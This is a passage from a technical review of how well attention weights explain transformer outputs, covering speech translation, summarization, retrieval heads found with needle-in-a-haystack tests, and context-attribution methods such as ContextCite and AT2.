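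The correlation was higher for recognition than for translation in both languages, by 0.07 to 0.08 for English speech and roughly 0.05 for Italian. So the task seems to matter, as one would expect if attention explains the output best when the output follows the source step by step. But the language of the speech mattered about as much. On average, the correlation was about 0.07 lower for translation than for recognition, and also about 0.07 lower for Italian speech than for English.

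Papi and colleagues attribute the language difference to the training data, which was 84% English. Both models also made about twice as many word errors when transcribing Italian (around 22%, compared with 11–12% for English). Attention may match measured importance more closely on tasks a model has learned well. If so, part of the gap between recognition and translation could also come from a difference in difficulty.

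### Context mixing

One possible reason for the mismatch is context mixing, in which the encoder spreads information between positions before cross-attention uses its output. Papi and colleagues take the term from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which measures context mixing across all components of an encoder layer, not just the attention weights.

To choose between homophones such as "their" and "there", a model needs the surrounding words. In "their house", the encoder can add information about "house" to the position where the speaker says "their". A decoder that attends only to that position would then be using both words, but its attention weights would show only one. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) measures such effects by setting the value vectors at one word's positions to zero and checking how much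 the representations of other words change.

To separate context mixing from other problems, Papi and colleagues made a second set of saliency maps by blanking the encoder's output vectors instead of parts of the spectrogram. These vectors already include any mixing done by the encoder, so if mixing were the only problem, attention should match the new maps almost perfectly. The correlations rose by 0.03 to 0.18, but only to between 0.52 and 0.75. Much of the mismatch must therefore come from something else, such as the lengths of the value vectors or later processing in the decoder.

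Even the rise may not be entirely due to context mixing. The researchers had to reduce the spectrogram maps to one score per time step, while the encoder maps already had that form. In a preliminary test on the base model, keeping the highest value in each time step gave a correlation of 0.572, while taking the average gave 0.459 with the same attention weights. That difference of 0.11 is as large as many of the differences they attribute to context mixing.

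### Is it really half?

The paper's title calls cross-attention "half explanation", and its text includes the claim that attention accounts for 49–63% of the input's relevance. Those percentages are the correlations for the small and large models, from 0.485 to 0.633, read as shares. However, the square of a correlation, not the correlation itself, gives the proportion of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other can account for. That proportion is about 35% for the base model, whose correlation is 0.588, and roughly 24–40% for the small and large models and 27–56% for the encoder outputs.

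The squared correlations aren't shares of relevance either, because the correlation can be the same whether attention covers half of the relevant time steps or all of them. Suppose a word depends equally on the last two of four time steps, so that its saliency scores are (0, 0, 1, 1), and all the attention goes to the third step. The correlation is 0.58, and half of the relevant steps get no attention. The correlation is also 0.58 if only the third step matters and attention is split equally between the third and fourth, although the only relevant step then gets attention.

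Some of the correlation also probably reflects timing alone. A map of when the speaker said each word would correlate with saliency too, even though it would contain no information about the model.

Papi and colleagues' deletion test is a more direct measure. They blanked the recording 5% at a time, starting with the parts that an explanation ranked highest, and tracked how quickly the base model's transcripts got worse. A higher score means the highly ranked parts mattered more to the transcripts.

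| Explanation | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Saliency, one score per time step | 52.9 |
| Saliency, full time and frequency detail | 91.3 |

Most of the 50-point gap between attention and the full saliency maps comes from the loss of frequency detail, which attention cannot provide. Attention was 11.7 points behind the saliency map that also has one score per time step, which is a fairer comparison. The test somewhat favours saliency because SPES, like the test, blanks parts of the spectrogram. Still, attention evidently misses some of the moments that mattered most. Papi and colleagues recommend using attention as a supplementary signal and not as an explanation by itself. Their results support this recommendation better than they support any particular percentage.

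### Summaries and their source sentences

A model writes an abstractive summary in its own words instead of extracting sentences, so the summary has no word-by-word counterpart in the article. *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) looked for attention heads with recognisable roles in a summarization transformer trained on news. Some heads focused on places, people or organisations, but these patterns did not hold for some articles. The heads of a second model, trained from a different random start, specialised differently.

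Later that year, in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), the same group disabled heads one at a time. Apart from a head trained to copy words, no single head significantly affected how many words the summaries shared with human ones. With further training, the researchers could remove 34 of 64 heads, including the one that focused on places, and the overlap score fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. This is a good reason not to read much into one head's heatmap. It is weaker evidence against attention as a whole, because other heads can compensate for a missing one and an average overlap score may hardly change when a summary loses a place name.

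*Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024) tests whether attention identifies the article sentences that contributed to a summary. Annotators marked these sentences for summaries that PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder transformer, generated from articles in two news datasets, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. The researchers then ranked each article's sentences with several methods. A score of 1 means that a method put the sentences in the same order as the annotators' votes.

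| Method | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, average of all layers and heads | 0.705 | 0.631 |
| LexRank | 0.750 | 0.660 |
| Word overlap with the summary | 0.848 | 0.911 |
| Removing the sentence | 0.898 | 0.880 |

LexRank did better than attention, even though it picks out sentences that are central to the article without using the summary. The last method measures a sentence's influence by how much the model's probability for its own summary drops when that sentence is removed.

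Human judgements are evidence of plausibility, and attention could disagree with them but still reflect what the model uses. When PEGASUS received only the sentences that annotators had marked, its summaries' word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 53.4 to 48.4 on XSum, so sentences the annotators considered unnecessary did affect the output. Leaving out the unmarked sentences caused no such drop on CNN/Daily Mail, so the same explanation doesn't account for attention's disagreement with the annotators there. The removal method also agreed with the annotators far better than attention did on both datasets.

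Comparing these two datasets also tests whether attention gets worse as the output moves away from the source's wording. In the XSum summaries, 74% of word pairs were new, compared with 19% in CNN/Daily Mail, where PEGASUS mostly copied. Attention scored higher on XSum, but so did LexRank, because about 30% of XSum sentences were source sentences, compared with only 15% in CNN/Daily Mail, which made source sentences easier to find by chance. The gap between attention and the removal method is more informative. It was 0.19 on XSum and 0.25 on CNN/Daily Mail, so attention was no closer to measured influence when the model stayed close to the article.

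The way Suhara and Alikaniotis read the weights may be part of the problem. They averaged all heads equally and, unlike Papi and colleagues, did not correct for attention sinks, which can raise the score of any sentence that contains one.

### Words that need one sentence, two or none

*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) studied single tokens in summaries by BART, another encoder-decoder transformer. For 17.6% of tokens on XSum, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq", versions of the model without access to the article made nearly the same prediction as the full model. As with "gentlemen" in translation, these predictions depend little on the source, so attention to the source can't explain much about them.

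For tokens that did depend on the article, they compared explanation methods by showing BART only the highest-ranked words or sentences, or by hiding them. Two gradient-based methods did better than last-layer attention with special tokens excluded. This test measures influence directly and doesn't rely on human judgement.

Many summary words can be predicted from a single source sentence. When BART saw one sentence at a time, the best sentence gave the chosen token a probability of at least 0.96 in half of the XSum cases and close to 1 in half of the CNN/Daily Mail cases. Attention's failure on summaries is therefore mostly not due to each word combining information from many sentences.

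Some words, though, depend on a combination of input sentences. In a summary about the mountain biker Atherton, BART's next word had a probability of 0.09 given one sentence, 0.16 given another, and 0.71 given both. Attention weights could be high for both sentences, but they can't show that neither is enough alone.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. BART wrote "Cameron" in a summary of an article that mentioned "the prime minister". Showing it only the word "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but hiding that word from the full article left the probability at 0.99. Attention to "minister" would look like a mistake in a test that removes one word at a time, even though that word alone was enough for BART to predict "Cameron".

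### Better results in clinical summaries

Recent work with decoder-only models is much more favourable to attention. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) traced summaries of radiology reports and doctor–patient conversations to their source sentences. They averaged attention across all layers and heads, matched each generated token with the source sentence that received the most attention, and kept the sentences that were matched to enough tokens. For text-only sources, this gave F1 scores of 88 to 97 out of 100 with two models, compared with 27 to 31 for randomly chosen sentences.

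Attention would be unlikely to score this well if paraphrasing alone made it useless. But the correct answers came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which judged which source sentences supported each statement. A sentence can support a statement without having caused the tested model to write it, and Yan and colleagues call their evidence correlational. The comparison methods also look weak. Matching sentences by their embeddings scored only 32 to 40, although simple word overlap had worked well for Suhara and Alikaniotis.

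Even when attention identifies the right source, the model may not have used it properly. For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with medical training, attention identified exactly the right source sentences for 2,477 statements, but the source fully supported only 63% of them.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether they could detect unsupported statements by looking for weak attention to any one source sentence. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.77 for HuatuoGPT and 0.59 for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with a similar architecture. Both models summarized the same documents, and the researchers combined the token scores in the way that worked best for each model, so the difference comes from the models, not the task.

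## Finding and disabling the heads that copy from long contexts

To answer a question about a long document, a language model often has to copy words from one place in the text, and a small share of its attention heads does much of the copying. Researchers find these retrieval heads by checking where each head attends while the model copies, then disable them to see what the model can no longer do. An average over all heads, like the one Yan and colleagues used for clinical summaries, can hide what these few heads do.

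### The needle test and the retrieval score

The needle-in-a-haystack test measures how well a model finds one fact in a long input. The tester inserts a short statement (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test to identify retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. One needle was a statement that nothing in San Francisco beats eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. They chose needles the models could not already know, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

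A head counts as copying a token from the needle if two conditions hold when the model writes that token. The position with the head's largest attention weight has to lie inside the needle, and it has to hold the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle has ten tokens and the model repeats all of them. A head whose largest weight is on the right token nine times has a score of 0.9. A head whose largest weight is on the right token only when the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", and on the start marker the other seven times, has a score of 0.3.

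Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, using three needles, each with its own question and haystack, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was at least 0.1. In models from four families, about 3–6% of heads met this threshold, while 45–73% never copied a needle token.

A head can pass the threshold by pointing to only one needle token in ten, so many retrieval heads attend somewhere else for most of the answer. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* used an even lower threshold of 0.01. The strongest heads are much more consistent. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long inputs, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every context that Wu and colleagues tried.

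### Masking the heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether models depend on these heads by masking them and running a new set of needle tests. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, models often gave part of the answer, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. With more retrieval heads masked, they gave fluent but made-up answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

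Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with newer models. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random five-character passphrase in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, used texts of about 32,000 tokens with eight questions each, and some questions required more than finding one statement. The table gives scores out of 100. The score for Ma and colleagues' random heads is the median of many random sets from the same layers as the retrieval heads.

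| Study and model | Heads masked | No masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayram, OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bayram, Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |

Masking retrieval heads hurt performance more than masking random heads in every case. But masking 64 random heads still lowered Llama's score on the harder test by 34 points, so masking random heads may have had no effect in Bayram's experiment only because the passphrase test was easy enough to leave the models with spare capacity.

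Bayram found that altering OLMo-2's top 30 retrieval heads one at a time never changed the score, but altering all 30 together lowered it. The same may be true of the summarization heads that Baan and colleagues disabled one at a time.

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on a more realistic task. They had GPT-4 write questions that could be answered from paragraphs of recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads had no significant effect. These losses are much smaller than those in the needle test, probably because many news questions have short answers that a model can partly recover from context or guess.

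### Short answers and step-by-step reasoning

The most useful comparison for studying task dependence keeps the model and the masked heads the same and changes only how the model answers. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and had it either give just the answer or write out its reasoning first.

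When Mistral gave only the answer, masking either retrieval heads or random heads barely changed its performance. When it reasoned step by step, masking retrieval heads hurt performance significantly. Wu and colleagues examined the errors and found that the model had missed important information in the question and invented something instead.

Their explanation is that short answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the model's feed-forward networks, whereas written reasoning has to keep referring back to the question and to earlier steps. This fits the exam questions well but the mathematics problems less well, because the model can't have stored the answer to a problem whose numbers it has just been given. A model of this size probably solves few such problems without writing out the steps, in which case masking could not have lowered its score much.

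Still, the comparison shows that a model can depend heavily on a group of heads for one kind of output and hardly at all for another, even when the questions are the same. A heatmap of those heads would explain little about an answer the model gives from memory, even if its input includes a relevant document.

### What selection and masking can establish

A head's retrieval score rises only when its most heavily weighted token matches the one the model is writing. Any heads chosen by this score will appear to point to the source of copied words, so a plot of their weights is not independent evidence that attention explains copying. The masking results are independent evidence, because a head could match the output without contributing to it.

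But masking a head removes everything it contributes, whatever its attention weights. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on "sandwich" and 0.1 on "eat", but the correct answer depends on the vector the head takes from "eat". Masking the head would spoil the answer even if its attention to "sandwich" wasn't essential. Testing the weights themselves requires removing or changing particular tokens or weights.

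Bayram's experiments come closer to this by changing where the heads attend. Most current models encode token positions by rotating parts of the query and key vectors at different speeds. Bayram set the slowest-rotating parts to zero in OLMo-2's top 30 retrieval heads. The value vectors aren't rotated, so this changes the attention weights but not the content the heads could pass on.

Setting 32 of the 128 entries in each vector to zero lowered the needle score from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random entries left it at 98%. Repeating the first test with 16 entries lowered the score to 88.5% in retrieval heads and had no effect in other heads from the same layers. The model therefore needs the retrieval heads to attend in roughly the right way. These tests don't rule out that a token with a weight of 0.3 has less influence than one with a weight of 0.1, because they didn't remove the tokens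 separately.

### When heads attend to the first token

Models sometimes fail the needle test even with no heads disabled, and Wu and colleagues checked where the retrieval heads attended in these cases. When the model copied the wrong part of the haystack, the heads were attending to that part. When it left out a detail, the heads had not attended to that piece of the needle. When it made up an answer, they were attending mostly to the first token of the input, an attention sink.

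As with the end tokens in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translation model, large weights on an uninformative token suggest that the output came from somewhere else. The output may still be correct. If a model answers correctly from memory, its retrieval heads have nothing to copy and may well attend to the first token too. Wu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with examples but don't measure how well it separates invented answers from correct ones, so it is better treated as a sign that the model did not copy than as a test for errors.

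### Heads that find relevant passages without copying them

A model that paraphrases a document may depend on a passage without repeating any of its words, and the retrieval score would miss the heads involved. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score heads by how much attention the words of the question give to the relevant passages. For a question $q$ and a set of relevant passages $D^*$, the score of head $h$ is

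$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{d \in D^*}\ \sum_{s \in d} \alpha^{h}_{t,s}$$

where $\alpha^{h}_{t,s}$ is the weight from question token $t$ to passage token $s$. If a question has two tokens, and they give 0.2 and 0.4 of their attention to the relevant passage, the score is 0.3. The calculation doesn't require an answer, only a record of which passages are relevant. Zhang and colleagues needed just 70 examples from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, to choose heads for one set of experiments, and 128 ordinary search questions for another.

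In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the copying heads did much less harm. This is surprising because the researchers had used the needle test to find the copying heads. The model apparently has to locate the needle before it can copy it, and heads that are active while it processes the question may contribute more to locating it.

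Zhang and colleagues then used attention to rank passages. They averaged the attention from the question to each passage over 16 heads, and subtracted the attention the passage got when the question was "N/A". This removes attention that the passage would attract whatever the question was, including attention due to sinks. The table compares ways of choosing the heads. BEIR is a collection of search tasks, scored by how high the relevant passages rank. For LongMemEval, the score is the percentage of relevant messages that the method retrieved.

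| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Copying | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

With the same model, task and test, the choice of heads changed the result by 10 to 26 points. Testing random heads would therefore suggest that attention is a poor guide to relevant messages, while testing query-focused heads would suggest the opposite.

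The improvement over copying heads could come from the new score or from the more natural examples, so Zhang and colleagues also applied the new score to needle tests. For Llama, this raised the BEIR result from 43.4 to 46.8, and using the natural examples as well raised it to 47.5. Most of the gain on search tasks therefore came from the new score, which doesn't require exact copying. On LongMemEval, the score and the examples each contributed about half of Llama's gain.

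Even if attention ranks the relevant passages highly, the model may not rely on them, since people decided which passages were relevant. A better test is to show the model only the passages that received the most attention. Llama-3.1-8B then answered over 10% better on LongMemEval and on a test of claims about whole books than it did with the full text. Those passages therefore usually contained enough for a good answer, but the model may have used other parts when it had the full text.

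### What the selected heads respond to

Ma and colleagues computed the attention keys for a document before any question existed. Llama-3.1-8B then processed each question by itself, and 16 selected heads compared it with the stored keys to pick 2,048 tokens for the model to read again. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the model scored 72.1 with the selected tokens and 69.4 with the full text. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, scored 66.0. At 32,000 tokens, the model scored 74.0 with the selected tokens and 83.8 with the full text, so the selection left out some information the model could otherwise use.

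These heads work largely by matching words. When a word from the question also appeared in the document, Llama's selected heads put 9% of that word's attention on the token right after the match, compared with 0.4% for the model's other heads. In Qwen2.5, the selected heads attended to the matching word itself.

In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, a text sets a variable to a value, sets a second variable equal to the first, and continues like this for five statements. The question mentions only the value. Because the heads match words, they can find the first statement, which contains the value, but not the later ones, and their selection never included all five. When the researchers added the missing statements, Llama's score rose from 35.8 to 98.8. A list of the passages that get the most attention from the question would therefore leave out most of the evidence needed for the answer.

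The heads evidently respond to some similarities in meaning as well as to identical words. On NoLiMa, a test whose questions share no informative words with the needle, BM25 scored 0.3 at 32,000 tokens, while the attention method scored 17.9 and the full text 15.5. All of these scores are low.

### Whether the same heads matter across models, lengths and tasks

Several results suggest that the list of useful heads in a model is fairly stable. This matters because a list that changed with every task would be of little use for explaining new outputs. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of base models and of versions trained further, for example for chat or longer inputs. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which is unsurprising because heads in separately trained models are numbered arbitrarily.

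Heads identified on shorter inputs also retrieve information from longer ones. Zhang and colleagues' method found 85.2% of the relevant LongMemEval messages at 128,000 tokens with heads chosen at 32,000, and 85.6% with heads chosen at the full length. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports the same for models that process images and text. On inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, masking heads identified at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy to 0% for finding images and 9.1% for finding text.

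The list of selected heads changes only a little with a different sample of questions. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their selection with three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the resulting 64-head lists shared at least 50 heads.

The method of selecting heads matters much more. Bayram compared heads that attended to the needle from just before the answer with heads that attended to it from the tokens of the answer. Of the heads selected by either method, only 22% were selected by both in Qwen2.5, and 47% in OLMo-2. In Mistral-7B, the choice of method changed the conclusion. With the first method, disrupting the position information in half the selected heads lowered the needle score by about 20 points, and doing the same to other heads also caused errors. With the second, the score fell to zero, and disrupting other heads made no difference.

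*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the confusing name "retrieval head" for heads that recall facts from the model's own knowledge, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan. The paper also describes separate heads that represent the task, such as naming a capital city. On average, 73% of those task heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples, but unrelated tasks often used different ones. Findings about heads that copy from a document may not apply to either kind.

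### Whether the same heads matter at every step

An average over 600 tests shows which heads copy often, but not which ones are copying at a given moment. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criteria separately to each token a model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met the criteria at a typical step, and 238 met them at least once.

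Lin and colleagues compared the active heads at each step with a fixed list of the 20 best heads on average. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Across five models, this overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. The overlap between the active heads at one step and the next was also modest, from 0.28 to 0.51. They conclude that a fixed list misses much of what happens during generation.

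Their figures for longer lists suggest that the active heads change from word to word, but nearly always within a fixed group of 100 that makes up 6–15% of each model's heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap fell to 0.12 when they extended the fixed list to 100 heads, and they take this as evidence that the active heads don't simply rotate within a larger fixed pool. But with 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap could not be much higher than 0.13 even if every active head were on the list. An overlap of 0.12 means that at least 12 of the 13 were. The same calculation puts at least 89% of active heads on the list of 100 in all five models.

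Lin and colleagues also masked whichever heads were active at each step and let the model choose the token again. This lowered needle scores more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. But the comparison favours the changing set, because they identified those heads by first letting the model produce the right token and then checking which heads pointed to it. The test also required the model to reproduce a long random string exactly, so one wrong character made the whole answer wrong.

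Finally, they tested whether choosing heads anew at each step helps in practice. A small network predicted which five heads would attend most to the supporting facts in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several passages. They then gave the model only the text around the positions those heads attended to. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for five fixed heads and about 0.37 for random ones. The advantage over fixed heads was below 0.02 in three other models, and in the smallest Llama model the fixed heads did better (0.54 against 0.50).

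Using ten heads instead of five lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 0.39 with heads chosen at each step and 0.38 with fixed heads. Random heads did about as well. Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra heads add noise. The number of heads affected the score more here than whether they were chosen at each step or fixed.

### Correct attention and wrong answers

Even when retrieval heads attend to the right place, the model may not produce the right answer. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which a model must follow a path through a long list of links. Each place on the path has exactly one link leading onward, so the model only needs to find the next link at each step.

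As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Yet at most steps, including many where the model answered wrongly, its query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% by attention.

The ranking is less precise than it may seem, because the top 5% of 1,000 links would be 50 links. The total attention on the correct link is more informative, and it fell sharply as the list grew, much as accuracy did. A link can rank near the top but contribute little to the output if thousands of other tokens share the rest of the attention.

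Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the weights. At each step, their method, DySCO, averages the attention of the retrieval heads to choose the most relevant tokens. Before generating the next token, it boosts those tokens in every head by adding a constant, $\log \beta$, to their attention scores, as Dangal and Shakya did for function words. For example, if the chosen tokens have 10% of a head's attention and $\beta$ is 3, their share rises to 25%.

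The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. LongBench v2 is a set of questions that require reasoning about long documents, and InfiniteBench here means multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the last row, the method uses retrieval heads to choose the tokens once, at the start, and then keeps boosting the same tokens.

| Method | Following a path, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | InfiniteBench, 128,000 tokens |
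|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| DySCO with random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Same tokens at every step | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

Boosting function words had not helped overall, but these results suggest that extra attention can help if it goes to tokens the model needs. On the path task, it helped only when retrieval heads chose the tokens. On LongBench v2, tokens chosen by random heads gave nearly half the gain, so part of the improvement there may come from concentrating attention in general.

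When the list was longest, at 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised the larger Qwen3-32B's score from 21 to 33 but Qwen3-8B's only from 1 to 2. Unless DySCO often boosted the wrong links, too little attention to the correct link can't be the only cause of failure.

Ye and colleagues used ordinary search questions to choose one fixed set of heads for each model, then applied it to every task. The heads stayed the same, but the set of tokens had to change from step to step. This supports the view that a stable group of heads can track changing information, even if some of them are more active at some moments than others.

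### Training the heads to copy more reliably

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used masking to improve models. Their method, RetMask, collects two responses to each instruction, one from the normal model and one from a copy with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the model to prefer the normal response. The instructions averaged only 64 tokens, so training on long inputs could not explain any improvement on long texts.

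For comparison, Ma and Okazaki trained another version with responses from a copy in which they had masked the same number of other heads. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B on 128,000-token inputs from HELMET, a collection of long-context tests. The average also includes three tasks not shown.

| Task | Before training | Retrieval heads masked | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding inserted facts | 95.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
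| Answering with citations | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Summarization | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 46.4 | 48.7 | 47.2 |

The relative gains for citations (70%) and re-ranking (32%) are large, although the scores remain low. Both tasks require the model to refer to particular passages, and masking other heads gave little or no improvement on them. Summarization improved slightly more when the researchers masked other heads, so its gain was not specific to retrieval heads. Scores for finding inserted facts were already almost at the maximum.

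The effect also depended on the model. Qwen3-8B improved by only 0.9 points at the same length, and training with randomly chosen heads did slightly better. Ma and Okazaki point out that copying ability is spread over more heads in Qwen3, so the remaining heads can make up for the masked ones and the two responses differ less. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only four models.

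After training, the retrieval scores of Llama's masked heads had risen by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The training rewarded only better responses, never attention to particular tokens, yet the masked heads attended more often to the tokens the model was copying. This suggests that such attention helps produce better responses. Confirming it would require undoing the change in attention and checking whether the gains disappeared.

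## Tracing answers to source passages with attention

Retrieval heads show where a model copies words from, but someone checking an answer usually wants to know which passages led to a whole statement. This matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. Context attribution scores the parts of that input by their influence on the answer.

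*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the passages that caused a model to write a statement from those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it. ContextCite's method looks for causes, while the citations a model writes into its own answer are usually meant to show support.

### Two scores for an attribution method

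An attribution method gives each source, such as a sentence or a passage, a score $\tau$. The top-k log-probability drop measures the influence of the $k$ highest-scoring sources by how far the log-probability of the generated statement $Y$ falls when they are removed together.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the numbers together. Researchers remove random sets of sources and, for each set $K_j$ that remains, compare the actual probability of the statement with the sum of the remaining sources' numbers:

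$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(Y \mid K_j)\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{s \in K_j} \tau_s\big\}_j\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sums put the probabilities in the right order.

Suppose a context has three sentences. Sentence A contains the answer, B adds a helpful detail and C is irrelevant. Given all three, the model assigns the answer a probability of 0.8. A good method scores A, B and C as 3, 1 and 0, while a poor one scores them as 1, 3 and 0.

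| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Sum of scores, good method | Sum of scores, poor method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The good method has an LDS of 1 and a top-1 drop of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, from removing its top sentence, A. The poor method ranks B first, so its top-1 drop is only 0.29, but its LDS is still 0.8. A method can therefore order most ablations correctly and still give a reader the wrong sentence.

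Using more than one top source also helps when two passages state the same fact, because a method that ranks both at the top will get a large top-2 drop.

Both scores can miss indirect influence, because researchers score each sentence of a longer answer with the earlier sentences left in place. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes that someone was born in 1990, then writes in the next sentence that the person is 34 years old. Removing the source of the birth year may barely affect the age, because the model can still calculate it from the previous sentence.

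### ContextCite and averaged attention

ContextCite estimates the influence of each sentence in the context without using attention. It removes each sentence with a probability of one half, records the probability $p$ of the original statement given the remaining sentences, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts $\log(p/(1-p))$ from which sentences were kept, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score. The linear model doesn't predict $p$ directly because its output could fall below 0 or above 1.

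In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica. This works because usually only a few sentences influence a given statement, and the fitting method, LASSO, pushes most coefficients to zero. The number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of influential sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other methods on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. Their attention method averaged the weights over all layers and heads and summed them for each sentence. This method scored close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini on the same tasks, so the difference came from the model. Attention rollout did worse than the simple average.

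ContextCite's linear model can fail when several sources contain the same information. If any one of five passages is enough to support the answer, on average only one random ablation in 32 removes all five. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then what "he" does, removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

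### Learning how much each head should count

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging the attention heads was the problem. Their method, AT2, uses the effects of ablations to learn one coefficient for each head.

1. For every head $h$, AT2 adds up the attention from a generated token to all the tokens of a source $s$, then averages this over the tokens of the statement. The result is $a_h(s)$.
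2. It multiplies each $a_h(s)$ by the head's coefficient $\theta_h$ and adds up the products:

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

3. To learn the coefficients, it removes random sets of tokens from training examples and adds up $\tau$ for those that remain. It adjusts $\theta$ until these sums correlate as closely as possible with $\log(p/(1-p))$ for the original statement.

The researchers used 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each. They started with all coefficients equal, which is the same as plain averaging, so any improvement comes from weighting some heads more than others.

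Suppose a model has two attention heads and its context has two passages, A and B. The answer depends on A, but the second head attends mostly to B.

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from head 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Attention from head 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score with coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| Score with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.095 |

Plain averaging ranks B first. If removing text that head 1 attends to usually hurts the answer in the training examples, and removing text that head 2 attends to usually doesn't, training will raise head 1's coefficient relative to head 2's. AT2 then ranks A first without any new ablations.

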